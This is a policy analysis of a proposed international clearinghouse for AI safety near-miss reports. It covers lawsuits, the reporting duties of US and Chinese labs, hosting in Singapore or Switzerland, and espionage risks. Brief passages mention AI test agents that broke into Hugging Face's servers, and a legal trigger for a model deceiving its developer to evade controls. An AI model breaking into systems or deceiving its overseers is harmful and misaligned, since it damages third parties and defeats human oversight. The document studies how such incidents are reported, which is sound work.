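The lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026 illustrate this risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued on 16 November, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Tech Policy Press reports that Florida had sued in June and eight other states in October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

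A near-miss report is evidence of what a company could have foreseen. If OpenAI had told a clearinghouse on 6 July that its test agents might have taken over a server, California could now quote the report to show that the company knew of the danger a week before the break-in ended.

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that it controls, unless a privilege protects them. A lab would have to produce its own copy of a report even if the clearinghouse had destroyed the original, and it could not destroy that copy once it expected a lawsuit. The other side can generally use a company's own statements against it. A lawyer's analysis would usually lose its protection as a confidential communication if the lab sent it to an outside body. The 2015 Act preserves that protection when a company shares threat information with the federal government, but has no such provision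 for sharing with a foreign clearinghouse.

Sending a report adds less legal risk than it seems, because people suing the lab could already demand its logs, messages and internal reviews. The report mainly saves them work by putting the lab's admission in one clear document. The lab can limit the damage by describing what happened without giving opinions on who was at fault.

Receiving a notice also creates a legal risk. If a lab ignored a notice's advice to check shared servers and then lost control of its agents in the same way, it would find it much harder to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. Some lawyers might advise labs not to join for this reason. Labs that did join would have a strong motive to check their systems and record the result.

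A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed American companies four business days to announce a cybersecurity incident after they decide that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Sending a confidential report does not start this period, but a company that had told eleven competitors that an incident was severe would find it hard to claim afterwards that it had not yet decided whether the incident was material. Staff who read notices could also guess the sender and trade its shares, so the clearinghouse would need to forbid such trading.

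### What a Chinese lab would risk

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan. A private clearinghouse is neither kind of body, so an ordinary report to one should not break this rule. This is less certain if the clearinghouse passes reports to a foreign regulator, or if courts in the country where it is based can order it to hand them over.

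A separate rule requires a government security assessment before "important data" leaves China. Since March 2024, companies have not had to apply for one unless officials have told them their data is important or published a notice saying so. A lab can therefore send some material with reasonable confidence, as long as officials have not identified it as important.

In China, giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization is a crime that can lead to life imprisonment in the gravest cases. State secrets can include scientific and technical information. Since July 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has also covered other documents and data "related to national security and interests", which it does not define precisely. These laws are unlikely to cover a report about a near miss with a shopping assistant, but they could easily cover one about an accident with a model that the army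 or a power company uses. The engineer who sent the report might find out only afterwards. No prosecution over an AI safety report appears to have become public, but an engineer at risk of prison would want more assurance than a company lawyer's opinion.

China also controls technology exports. Its catalogue of restricted technologies includes some AI techniques, such as personalized recommendation, so a report that explained one in detail could need a licence. China can also restrict exports to particular recipients. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that in June China barred exporters from supplying ten American companies with goods with both civilian and military uses, in response to an American blacklist. The ten included drone makers and rare-earth producers but no frontier lab. If China listed an American frontier lab, a Chinese lab sending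 it a report would have much the same problem as an American lab writing to Huawei.

### When the lab must also tell a regulator

The deadlines for the reports that labs owe their regulators differ widely.

| Rule | What the lab must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's cyber incident rules | Incidents in the top three of four grades | Four hours for most companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
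| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |

The EU's AI Act creates the European duty, and the code sets out how its signatories can comply. According to the Future of Life Institute, the first report is followed by updates every four weeks, a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and five years of record-keeping. In China, older rules on generative AI also require companies to report unlawful content and misuse by users. Z.ai told the institute that it had set up contacts with government agencies and a procedure for reaching them within 24 hours.

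Most near misses trigger none of these duties, so a lab can often send a report of one abroad without having to report it to any regulator. Gomez and colleagues found that all four of the EU's categories of serious incident require actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. In California, they found only one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

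The dates and wording of a report on a serious incident could become evidence that the lab broke reporting rules at home. Suppose a lab discovers a critical incident on 1 March and describes it to the clearinghouse the next day. It must tell California by 16 March but does so on 20 March. The confidential report proves that the lab knew in time. If the lab never told California because it considered the event minor, a "severe" grade on the form it sent abroad would be hard to explain. The lab should check its duties at home before writing to the clearinghouse, file any urgent official report first, and give the same facts in both.

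Under China's four-hour reporting limit, the Chinese government will almost always learn of a serious cyber incident before a foreign clearinghouse does. A Chinese lab could still keep its name from foreign rivals, but its own regulator would know it.

A notice can create duties for its readers too. Companies that have signed the EU code must watch outside sources, including incident databases, for signs of serious incidents involving their models. A lab that searched its logs because of a notice might find something it must then report to the EU. This is probably good for safety, but it is another reason for a cautious lab to prefer not to know about possible incidents.

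### Protections that governments could offer

The most basic protection is written permission from the Commerce Department, which could issue a rule allowing labs to send defined kinds of safety notice to named Chinese companies. The department did something similar in 2020, when it let American companies share certain technology in technical standards bodies without a licence after Huawei's listing had disrupted their work there. It extended the exemption to other listed companies in 2022. A published rule would be safer than an advisory opinion, since three old opinions on remote access did not prevent the June letter.

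China would have to give matching permission, and several agencies would need to agree on it. They could approve the fields of a standard form in advance, so a lab would need new approval only for material the form did not cover.

A safe harbour would go further, with each government promising not to punish a lab or restrict its products because of a report the lab sent promptly and honestly. The promise would not cover deliberate wrongdoing. China's cyber incident rules already allow officials to be lenient with companies that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. In the United States, the promise would have to cover the product as well as the lab that sent the report. The June ban followed a tip from another company, so a promise that applied only to Anthropic's own reports would not have prevented it.

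A regulator's promise does not bind people who sue for damages, so separate rules would have to limit the use of reports in court. A 2005 American law protects reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organizations. Injured patients generally cannot use these reports in court, but they can still get their medical records. Congress could protect AI safety reports the same way. Victims generally could not use a lab's report as an admission, but they could still get the facts from its logs.

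The last option is to send reports through national nodes. An American lab gets more protection under the 2015 Act when it reports to its own government than when it reports to a foreign foundation, and officials could then share what they learned abroad on their own authority. In China, a node may be the only lawful route for anything sensitive. But the government behind a node can ban the lab's product, so without a safe harbour, the lab could be worse off than if the node didn't exist.

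### A lab's decision as a calculation

Permission comes first, because a responsible company will not weigh the benefits of breaking the law. Once a report is lawful, a lab that considers only its own interests will send it if

*V* > *K* + *pL*

Here *V* is the expected value of the warnings that other labs send in return, *K* is the cost of preparing the report, *p* is the chance that sending it exposes the lab, and *L* is the loss if that happens. *p* includes only the added chance of exposure, since some incidents would come out anyway.

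The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose *V* is $2 million, *K* is $200,000 and *p* is 10%. Exposure would cost the lab $50 million, made up of $35 million from government restrictions, $10 million from lawsuits and $5 million from lost customers.

| Protection | *p* | *L* | *K* + *pL* | Does the lab report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $50 million | $5.2 million | No |
| Limits on use in court | 10% | $40 million | $4.2 million | No |
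| De-identification that halves the risk | 5% | $50 million | $2.7 million | No |
| Safe harbour from government action | 10% | $15 million | $1.7 million | Yes |

The safe harbour changes the answer because government action accounts for most of the loss in this example. That assumption seems fair for a lab whose main product could disappear from the market in 90 minutes. If lawsuits accounted for $35 million instead, limits on use in court would change the answer. De-identification alone could also change it, but only by cutting the chance of exposure below 3.6%, which would be hard with twelve possible senders.

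*V* is the least certain number. It should include only the value of the warnings that a lab would lose by staying silent. If the clearinghouse sends every notice to every member, a silent lab loses very little, and *V* might be $100,000. The lab would then stay silent even if exposure were impossible, because preparing the report costs twice that.

A waiver like the one that American pilots get could solve this. Suppose the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering the incident on its own, and promises not to impose the $35 million restriction if the lab has already reported. That promise is worth $1.75 million to the lab. The promise and the $100,000 together exceed the $1.7 million cost of reporting under a safe harbour, so the lab would report even if it expected almost nothing from its rivals.

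## Should the host be Singapore, Switzerland or an international organization?

Labs would also need to trust the country where the clearinghouse kept its reports, because American and Chinese promises not to punish labs for reporting would not bind that country's police and courts. Singapore and Switzerland are the most plausible hosts, but a UN agency or another existing organization could also host it.

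### What a host would need

The host has to be acceptable to both governments, because either can forbid its labs to take part. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the charge groundless. Asia Times (2026) quotes a Chinese columnist who believes Washington is using the AI talks to push global rules that serve its own interests. Each government would quickly suspect a host that looked like the other's ally.

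The host would also need to offer:

- legal immunity for files and staff;
- people who understand frontier models and can work in English and Chinese;
- a quick start, and staff who can answer urgent reports at any hour;
- secure communications;
- steady money, which Suleyman and colleagues considered essential to the independence of their proposed expert panel; and
- enough independence from both countries' AI supply chains that neither could easily put pressure on the host.

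Funding should be easy to find. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Two desks would need ten people, and another ten managers, lawyers and security staff would bring the total to twenty. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year.

The host probably can't be fully independent of the AI chip supply chain. Singapore and Switzerland both rely on American AI chips, and a US export rule issued in January 2025 and later abandoned would have limited how many each could buy. The clearinghouse could run on ordinary servers, so the main danger is that a government might threaten the host's wider AI industry.

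### How a headquarters agreement protects files

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between a host state and an international body that sets out the body's immunities. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's *Immunity of International Organisations* (FDFA, 2026), immunity also depends on the body's own statutes and any protocol among its members. If the agreement makes the archives inviolable, the host's police may not search them and its courts may not order the body to hand them over. Staff normally have immunity for their official acts, so a court could not make an analyst reveal which lab sent a report.

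Singapore's rules for the Bank for International Settlements are a useful model for a clearinghouse. The bank serves central banks, including those of the United States and China, and has its headquarters in Basel and a technology centre in Singapore. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Bank for International Settlements) Order 2020* (Government Gazette, 2020) protects the bank's property "wherever located, by whomsoever held and in whatever format (digital or otherwise)". Similar wording could protect files that a clearinghouse stored with a commercial cloud company.

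The order has exceptions. Officials need the general manager's consent to enter the bank's offices, except in a fire or other emergency, when consent is assumed. The general manager must also waive an employee's immunity if it impedes justice and waiving it would not harm the bank. A clearinghouse would therefore need to encrypt its files even inside protected offices, and its agreement should rule out any waiver that would reveal a sender.

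A host's promise to protect an intermediary's archives binds only the host. Singapore's law can protect them "wherever located", but a judge in California does not have to follow it. The United Nations has an advantage because both the United States and China have joined the 1946 convention that makes UN archives inviolable. An American law of 1945 lets the president grant similar protection to other international bodies if the United States takes part in them under a treaty or an act of Congress, but China would have to grant its own protection separately.

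Host states usually give immunity to bodies created by governments, but American labs that shared information with such a body might lose the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress could fix this by naming the clearinghouse in the act.

### Singapore's case

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned US–China alert system lacks private-sector involvement. Singapore has some experience getting companies from both countries to work together. In April 2025 it held a meeting on AI safety research that, according to Wired, drew people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting led to a document called the Singapore Consensus.

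A second meeting, in May 2026, produced a new edition by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. These are eight of the seventeen companies that might use a clearinghouse, but none of the five Chinese start-ups is represented. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Brian Tse of Concordia AI sat on the steering committee, so people at the two organizations already know each other.

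The 2026 text calls shared infrastructure for reporting incidents an "area of mutual interest" for countries and companies, and compares it to rival aircraft makers pooling accident data. It also lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities. But the document sets research priorities and is not a policy agreement, so engineers who helped write it did not commit their employers to reporting anything. It is good evidence that Singapore can bring the right people together, but much weaker evidence that their companies would share information about their failures.

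Singapore also has technical staff. Its AI safety institute, at Nanyang Technological University, grew out of a research centre that the government set up with S$50 million. Many people in Singapore work in both English and Chinese, and the city shares a time zone with Beijing.

Singapore's immunities law is flexible about which organizations it covers. The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1948) lets the president grant immunity to any organization whose members include Singapore and at least one foreign government. The president can also grant it to organizations on a short list, which the minister can extend by publishing a notice. The list contains an international court for the law of the sea, the Bank for International Settlements and, since January 2025, the OECD. However, the Act does not allow more protection than an international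 agreement requires, so a private foundation could not get immunity just by asking.

The legal step can be quick. The order for the bank came into force twenty days after the president made it, though negotiations must have taken longer. Singapore also has experience protecting sensitive communications. Its *Diplomatic and Consular Relations (Permanent Court of Arbitration) Order 2007* lets the court send papers by courier or in a bag with diplomatic status, and another order makes all of INTERPOL's archives inviolable in Singapore.

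### Singapore's exposure to the chip dispute

Singapore tries to stay on good terms with both powers. China is its largest trading partner, while the United States is its largest foreign investor and may use Singapore's air and naval bases under an agreement that runs until 2035. In December 2025 Singapore also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and AI supply chains. China has nonetheless accepted Singapore as host of the ReCAAP anti-piracy centre.

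The more immediate problem is that American officials suspect companies in Singapore of helping China get AI chips. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys from Nvidia, to its trade blacklist, according to Hindustan Times' *Singapore probes Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US adds firm to trade blacklist* (2026). American authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised to continue Singapore's own investigation. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

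Singapore is prosecuting four people accused of lying to obtain servers with Nvidia chips and then sending the servers to China (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). One of the accused, an executive at Aperia Group, pleaded not guilty.

After these cases, Beijing may think Singapore is enforcing American export controls if it polices the chip trade strictly, but if it is lenient, members of Congress will ask why technical reports for Chinese labs should pass through a city where chips go missing. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026) expected the affair to leave the country less room to manoeuvre on chips, and it could well limit a clearinghouse in the same way.

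### Switzerland's case

Switzerland has been permanently neutral since 1815 and has long acted as a protecting power, which represents one country in another when the two have no diplomatic relations. It took on this role for the United States in Iran in 1980. The Wall Street Journal reported that after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the United States sent an encrypted fax to the Swiss embassy in Tehran, and the ambassador delivered the message by hand.

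Washington and Beijing have embassies in each other's capitals, so they do not need a third country to act as a protecting power. But their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and negotiated a tariff truce there a year later. The Financial Times reported that a private mediation group arranged two private meetings in Geneva in 2023 between Chinese experts and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a contributor from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva.

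The protection a body gets in Switzerland depends heavily on its legal form. The table combines the conditions in the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) with the more detailed rules in the *Host State Ordinance*.

| Legal form | Main conditions | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty secretariat | A treaty gives it tasks | Up to full immunity |
| International institution | It resembles an intergovernmental organization, does similar work and has international recognition | Up to full immunity |
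| Quasi-governmental organization | Most members are states or public bodies | Inviolable archives and tax benefits, but no immunity from lawsuits |
| Other international body | It works closely with states or international organizations and already plays a key role | Up to full immunity, in exceptional cases |
| Non-governmental organization | It is an association or foundation under Swiss law | No immunity |

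A private foundation in Geneva would be the easiest to set up, but Swiss courts could order it to open its files. A quasi-governmental organization with twelve labs as full members would need at least thirteen states or public bodies to outnumber them. It would be simpler to let labs use the service without making them members.

A body can sometimes be recognized as an international institution without a treaty, because a policy document adopted by "a group of States" can be enough. A joint American and Chinese statement endorsing the clearinghouse might therefore qualify, though two states may be too few to count as a group. Having private partners does not rule a body out, since Gavi, an alliance of governments, companies and charities that buys vaccines for poor countries, gained this status in 2009.

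The Act also allows a short trial. The Swiss government can let its foreign ministry grant immunities for a limited period, and it has to consult the cantons (Switzerland's regional governments) only if the immunities last a year or more. An eleven-month pilot could skip that consultation. The government may revoke immunities if it finds abuse, so the headquarters agreement should give the clearinghouse time to remove or destroy its files first.

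Switzerland can afford to help. The Act allows interest-free building loans repayable over 50 years, as well as free premises and staff. The country is also preparing an AI summit in Geneva for 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the cost at nearly six million francs, more than the twenty-person clearinghouse would cost for a year. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, says governments, companies and researchers can take part in preparatory events. One of these events would suit a trial with invented incidents.

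### Doubts about Swiss neutrality

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests there, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. The Swiss government says neutrality bars it from taking part in wars but not from imposing economic sanctions. That is a defensible reading of the law, but it would not reassure a Chinese lab. If the EU sanctioned the lab and Switzerland followed, a clearinghouse in Geneva might have to stop writing to the lab unless its headquarters agreement provided an exemption.

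Switzerland also takes positions on AI that Beijing may dislike. It chairs the Freedom Online Coalition in 2026. In July, a Swiss minister called, on behalf of about forty countries, for AI to be firmly rooted in human rights, and warned of arbitrary surveillance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Older doubts about Swiss neutrality come from Crypto AG, a Swiss encryption machine company that the CIA secretly owned.

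### Existing international organizations

An existing international organization would already have offices, staff and legal status. But the organizations with the most relevant experience are missing either the United States or China, and those that include both work slowly.

| Organization | Who belongs | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 states, including both countries | United States |
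| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 states, plus companies and universities | United States, if the work went beyond technical matters |
| OECD | 38 countries, including the United States but not China | China |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding states, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, but not the United States | United States |

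UN Secretary-General António Guterres has nearly proposed part of what a clearinghouse would do. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common, independently overseen ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But his term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to do most of the work of persuading countries.

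The UN has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members and assesses evidence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that its chairs made no policy recommendations because they did not want to politicize it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A clearinghouse hosted by the UN would probably have to compete with capacity-building for money and attention.

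The United States would be the greater obstacle. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international organizations, and the next month it voted against the appointment of the Scientific Panel. It also sent an adviser rather than a senior official to speak at the Dialogue. The WHO's experience after the American withdrawal suggests that experts might keep exchanging some information, but it would be unwise to set up a new body that depends on this.

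The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, has a better chance. The United States and China both take it seriously, and its secretary-general in mid-2026 was an American who had succeeded a Chinese engineer. Companies can join it directly. But its recent AI work is mostly about access and standards. Tanner and colleagues report that its new AI for Good commission has about 44 members and gives priority to the 2.2 billion people who are offline. The executives they name all come from American or Canadian companies. The ITU would have to hire people who can read an agent's logs, and its member states might take years to agree on the mandate.

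China is unlikely to let its labs share confidential information with the OECD or the network of safety institutes, because it cannot join either. The network also has no legal personality, so it could not own an archive or sign a headquarters agreement. Both organizations could still help from outside. The OECD already has an incident monitor and a reporting form, and the safety institutes have some of the best government testers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus had contributors from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and from a Chinese state research academy, so their experts can at least work together on methods.

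No American lab could safely report a near miss to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whatever its headquarters agreement promised. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, but its headquarters are in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to the needs of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing would object just as strongly to a clearinghouse run by Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks, so smaller countries evidently do not feel they have to choose between them.

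### Dividing the work between two countries

Singapore and Switzerland could host the clearinghouse together by signing a treaty with each other, putting its legal seat in Geneva and opening a technical office in Singapore. Each country's law protects bodies created by treaty, and neither law requires the United States or China to be a member. The Bank for International Settlements already has protected offices in both countries. The American and Chinese governments would still have to let their labs take part, but neither would have to join a new international organization.

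The arrangement would also make it harder to seize readable files. Each office could store encrypted reports, while custodians in the two countries each held half of the information needed to decrypt them. If a spy had a 2% chance a year of obtaining each half, independently of the other, the chance of obtaining both in the same year would be 0.04%. But if each custodian were unreachable 1% of the time, the reports would be inaccessible about 2% of the time.

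A third custodian in another country would help. If any two of the three could open a file, the spy's chance of opening it would rise to about 0.12%, but staff would be locked out only 0.03% of the time. These rates are invented, and a skilled intelligence service might attack all three custodians in the same way. It would be safest to use this protection for stored originals and keep urgent notices, which need less secrecy, on a faster system.

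Offices in Geneva and Singapore would not provide cover around the clock if they kept ordinary hours. In winter, a Geneva office that closed at 5 p.m. would close at 8 a.m. San Francisco time, and a Singapore office that opened at 9 a.m. would open at 5 p.m. San Francisco time. Both would be closed for almost the whole Californian working day. To fill the gap, the Geneva staff would need an evening shift and someone would have to work nights.

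### Ranking the hosts

| Host | Acceptable to both governments | Immunity | Technical skill | Speed | Secure communications | Money | Supply-chain independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and Singapore together | Possible | Good, with a treaty | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Switzerland | Possible | Good, with the right legal form | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Singapore | Possible, but chip cases hurt | Good, with a treaty | Good | Good | Good | Good | Weak |
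| ITU | Doubtful | Good | Fair | Slow | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Other UN body | No, because of Washington | Best | Fair | Slow | Fair | Weak | Good |
| OECD | No, because of Beijing | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Weak |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No, because of Beijing | None of its own | Best | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| WAICO | No, because of Washington | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Probably good | Weak |

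A refusal by either government outweighs everything else, so adding up the columns would be misleading. The OECD, for example, does well on most criteria but would get no reports from Chinese labs. The joint arrangement ranks first because its technical team could work where American and Chinese labs already meet, while its legal seat would be outside the dispute over chips. Switzerland alone ranks second, Singapore third and the ITU fourth. The others are realistic only as partners.

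Switzerland's lead over Singapore is narrow and depends on the chip cases. If the United States and Singapore settled them, Singapore's languages, contacts with labs and quick procedures would probably put it ahead. Singapore would also move ahead if Switzerland adopted European sanctions against a Chinese AI company. A change in US policy could make the ITU, or even a new UN body, a better host than either country, since UN archives are already protected in the United States and China. If the American or Chinese government insisted on a seat on the governing board, the two hosts could no longer found the body alone. The choice of city would then matter less than getting both governments to sign the same treaty.

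## How could the clearinghouse be spied on, captured or pressured?

A headquarters agreement would not stop a spy on the clearinghouse's staff from copying its files. Governments have also subpoenaed, sanctioned and secretly owned organizations that users thought were neutral. The best-known case of secret ownership happened in Switzerland, one of the two most plausible hosts for the clearinghouse.

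### Crypto AG and the Swiss officials who knew

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments around the world. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970, and it sold many customers machines whose codes the two services could break. The Germans left in 1993 and the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020.

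*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence (GPDel), found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. The service let them continue and gathered technical details so that it could break the codes too, and later did so with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

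The heads of the Swiss intelligence service shared the secret about Crypto AG with at most two other employees, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates and explains the findings. No defence minister learned of it before 2019. The federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it, because the intelligence service withheld what it knew.

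Beijing would probably find the Swiss role more troubling than the American one, because it means the host country took part. The GPDel also found that Swiss law in 2020 still allowed a foreign agency to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries, provided the agency worked with Swiss intelligence. Singapore has had no comparable public inquiry, so outsiders can't tell whether its record is better.

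The Swiss government seems to have avoided Crypto AG's weak machines because its experts could inspect the devices it bought and influence their design. A clearinghouse could allow similar scrutiny by publishing its encryption code, letting experts from both countries examine its equipment, and naming every donor and supplier. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest open development of tools that verify claims about AI, with large rewards for anyone who finds a hidden flaw.

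Inspection is not foolproof, however. Another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to Swiss federal agencies and at least two private companies. Good encryption also doesn't protect a report from an analyst who has opened it.

### Swift and the American subpoenas

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. Until the end of 2009 it kept its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over data from the American server for terrorism investigations. Swift (2009) explained that it had to obey because it did substantial business and stored data in the United States.

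The New York Times revealed in June 2006 that the US government was tapping Swift data. According to Finextra's *US government taps Swift data*, some officials told the newspaper that an urgent, temporary measure had become permanent without specific approval from Congress.

Swift negotiated limits on the searches, then added a centre in Switzerland and split its traffic into two zones, so that from January 2010 messages between European banks no longer went to the United States. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French judge whom the European Commission had chosen to review the programme, warned that the move could seriously weaken it, according to Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009).

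The European Union then restored much of the access by treaty. Since August 2010 the Treasury has been able to request data held in Europe if Europol, the EU's police agency, confirms that the request meets the treaty's conditions. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) counts 29,807 American searches between December 2018 and November 2021. Overseers checked them all, questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. The blocking rate of about 0.4% could mean the analysts were careful or the overseers were lenient.

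Swift moved its data, which gave European governments a say in who could read it but did not end American access. Not storing data at all protected it better. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* notes that Swift does not archive one type of European payment file, so no subpoena can retrieve those files from Swift.

A clearinghouse should have no servers, offices or subsidiaries in the United States or China, and should store as little as possible. American courts could still order American labs to hand over their own copies, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. Staff should write every notice assuming that both governments will read it.

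### The Red Cross breach

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in Geneva, helps people find relatives lost through war, disaster or migration. In January 2022 it discovered that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people. ICRC (2022) dates the break-in to 9 November 2021, so the hackers had been inside its systems for about 70 days.

The hackers got in through a known flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched. They had written code specifically for the ICRC's servers, and most of their files got past its anti-malware software. The data was encrypted, but the hackers posed as legitimate users and administrators, so the system decrypted it for them. The ICRC does not know who they were. Because it kept its systems separate, the hackers reached no other servers.

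The ICRC installs tens of thousands of software fixes a year and still missed this one. A clearinghouse with twenty employees would have a harder time in 2026, now that AI models find flaws so quickly. If 1% of the roughly 2,500 serious flaws that Epoch AI counted for July had affected the clearinghouse's software, its staff would have had to install 25 urgent fixes that month. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without a human hacker, and a state could direct similar agents at a small office in Geneva day and night.

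Deleting reports early would limit what a thief could take. Suppose the clearinghouse received 40 reports a year. It would hold about 10 originals at any time if it destroyed them after 90 days, and 200 if it kept them for five years. An intruder who stayed for 70 days would also see about eight new reports arrive, so would get about 18 originals under the shorter limit and 208 under the longer one.

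Those 18 could still be the most sensitive documents the labs wrote that season. Analysts should open originals only on computers that never connect to the internet, and carry the finished notice to another machine. This would slow urgent cases by perhaps an hour and would not protect against a dishonest analyst.

### Interpol's missing president

Interpol passes requests and warnings among the police forces of 196 countries. In November 2016 its members elected Meng Hongwei, then a vice-minister in China's Ministry of Public Security, as president. Human rights groups feared that China would use the position to pursue its critics abroad.

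There is little public evidence that it did. Interpol's president chairs meetings, while the secretary general runs the organization day to day. In February 2018, during Meng's term, Interpol deleted a notice that China had obtained against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur campaigner living in Germany.

Meng, Interpol's president, travelled to China in September 2018 and disappeared. Interpol had to ask Beijing where he was, and on 7 October it received his resignation. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. Whether or not he was guilty, China had removed Interpol's president without consulting Interpol. A Chinese analyst at a clearinghouse would know that they too could be detained on a visit home.

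Interpol's notices are easier to misuse than its presidency. A red notice asks police everywhere to find and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol's constitution forbids it to act in political cases, but Russia, China, Turkey and other members have used the system against dissidents and business opponents. Since 2016 an Interpol team has reviewed red notices before publication. But governments can also send a similar request, called a diffusion, directly to other countries' police, and Interpol has generally checked these only after they went out.

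A lab could try to use a safety notice against a competitor, for example by describing a weakness that only one company's model could have. To prevent this, the clearinghouse should review every message before releasing it and give members no way to broadcast directly to one another. This gives the reviewers a lot of power, so an American and a Chinese board member should each be able to see which notices the staff rejected and why, but not who sent them.

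### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. By May, according to Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunals work* (2025), Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts, and the court's American employees had heard that they risked arrest if they went home. Some charities stopped working with the court, and the leaders of one would not answer its emails. Microsoft, which had provided Khan's email account, denied cutting off services to the court.

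By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned nine staff members of the International Criminal Court (ICC), including six judges, WOKV reported. The sanctions barred them and their families from entering the country and blocked even basic financial services. In August 2026 the United States also sanctioned the court's president and a senior trial lawyer, and gave others until 17 September to wind up dealings with them, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026).

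On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the measure cuts the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and gives American businesses six months to end their ties. The Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) quotes a court official who said that more than 90% of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the beginning of 2025. The institute expects European companies to cut ties too, out of fear.

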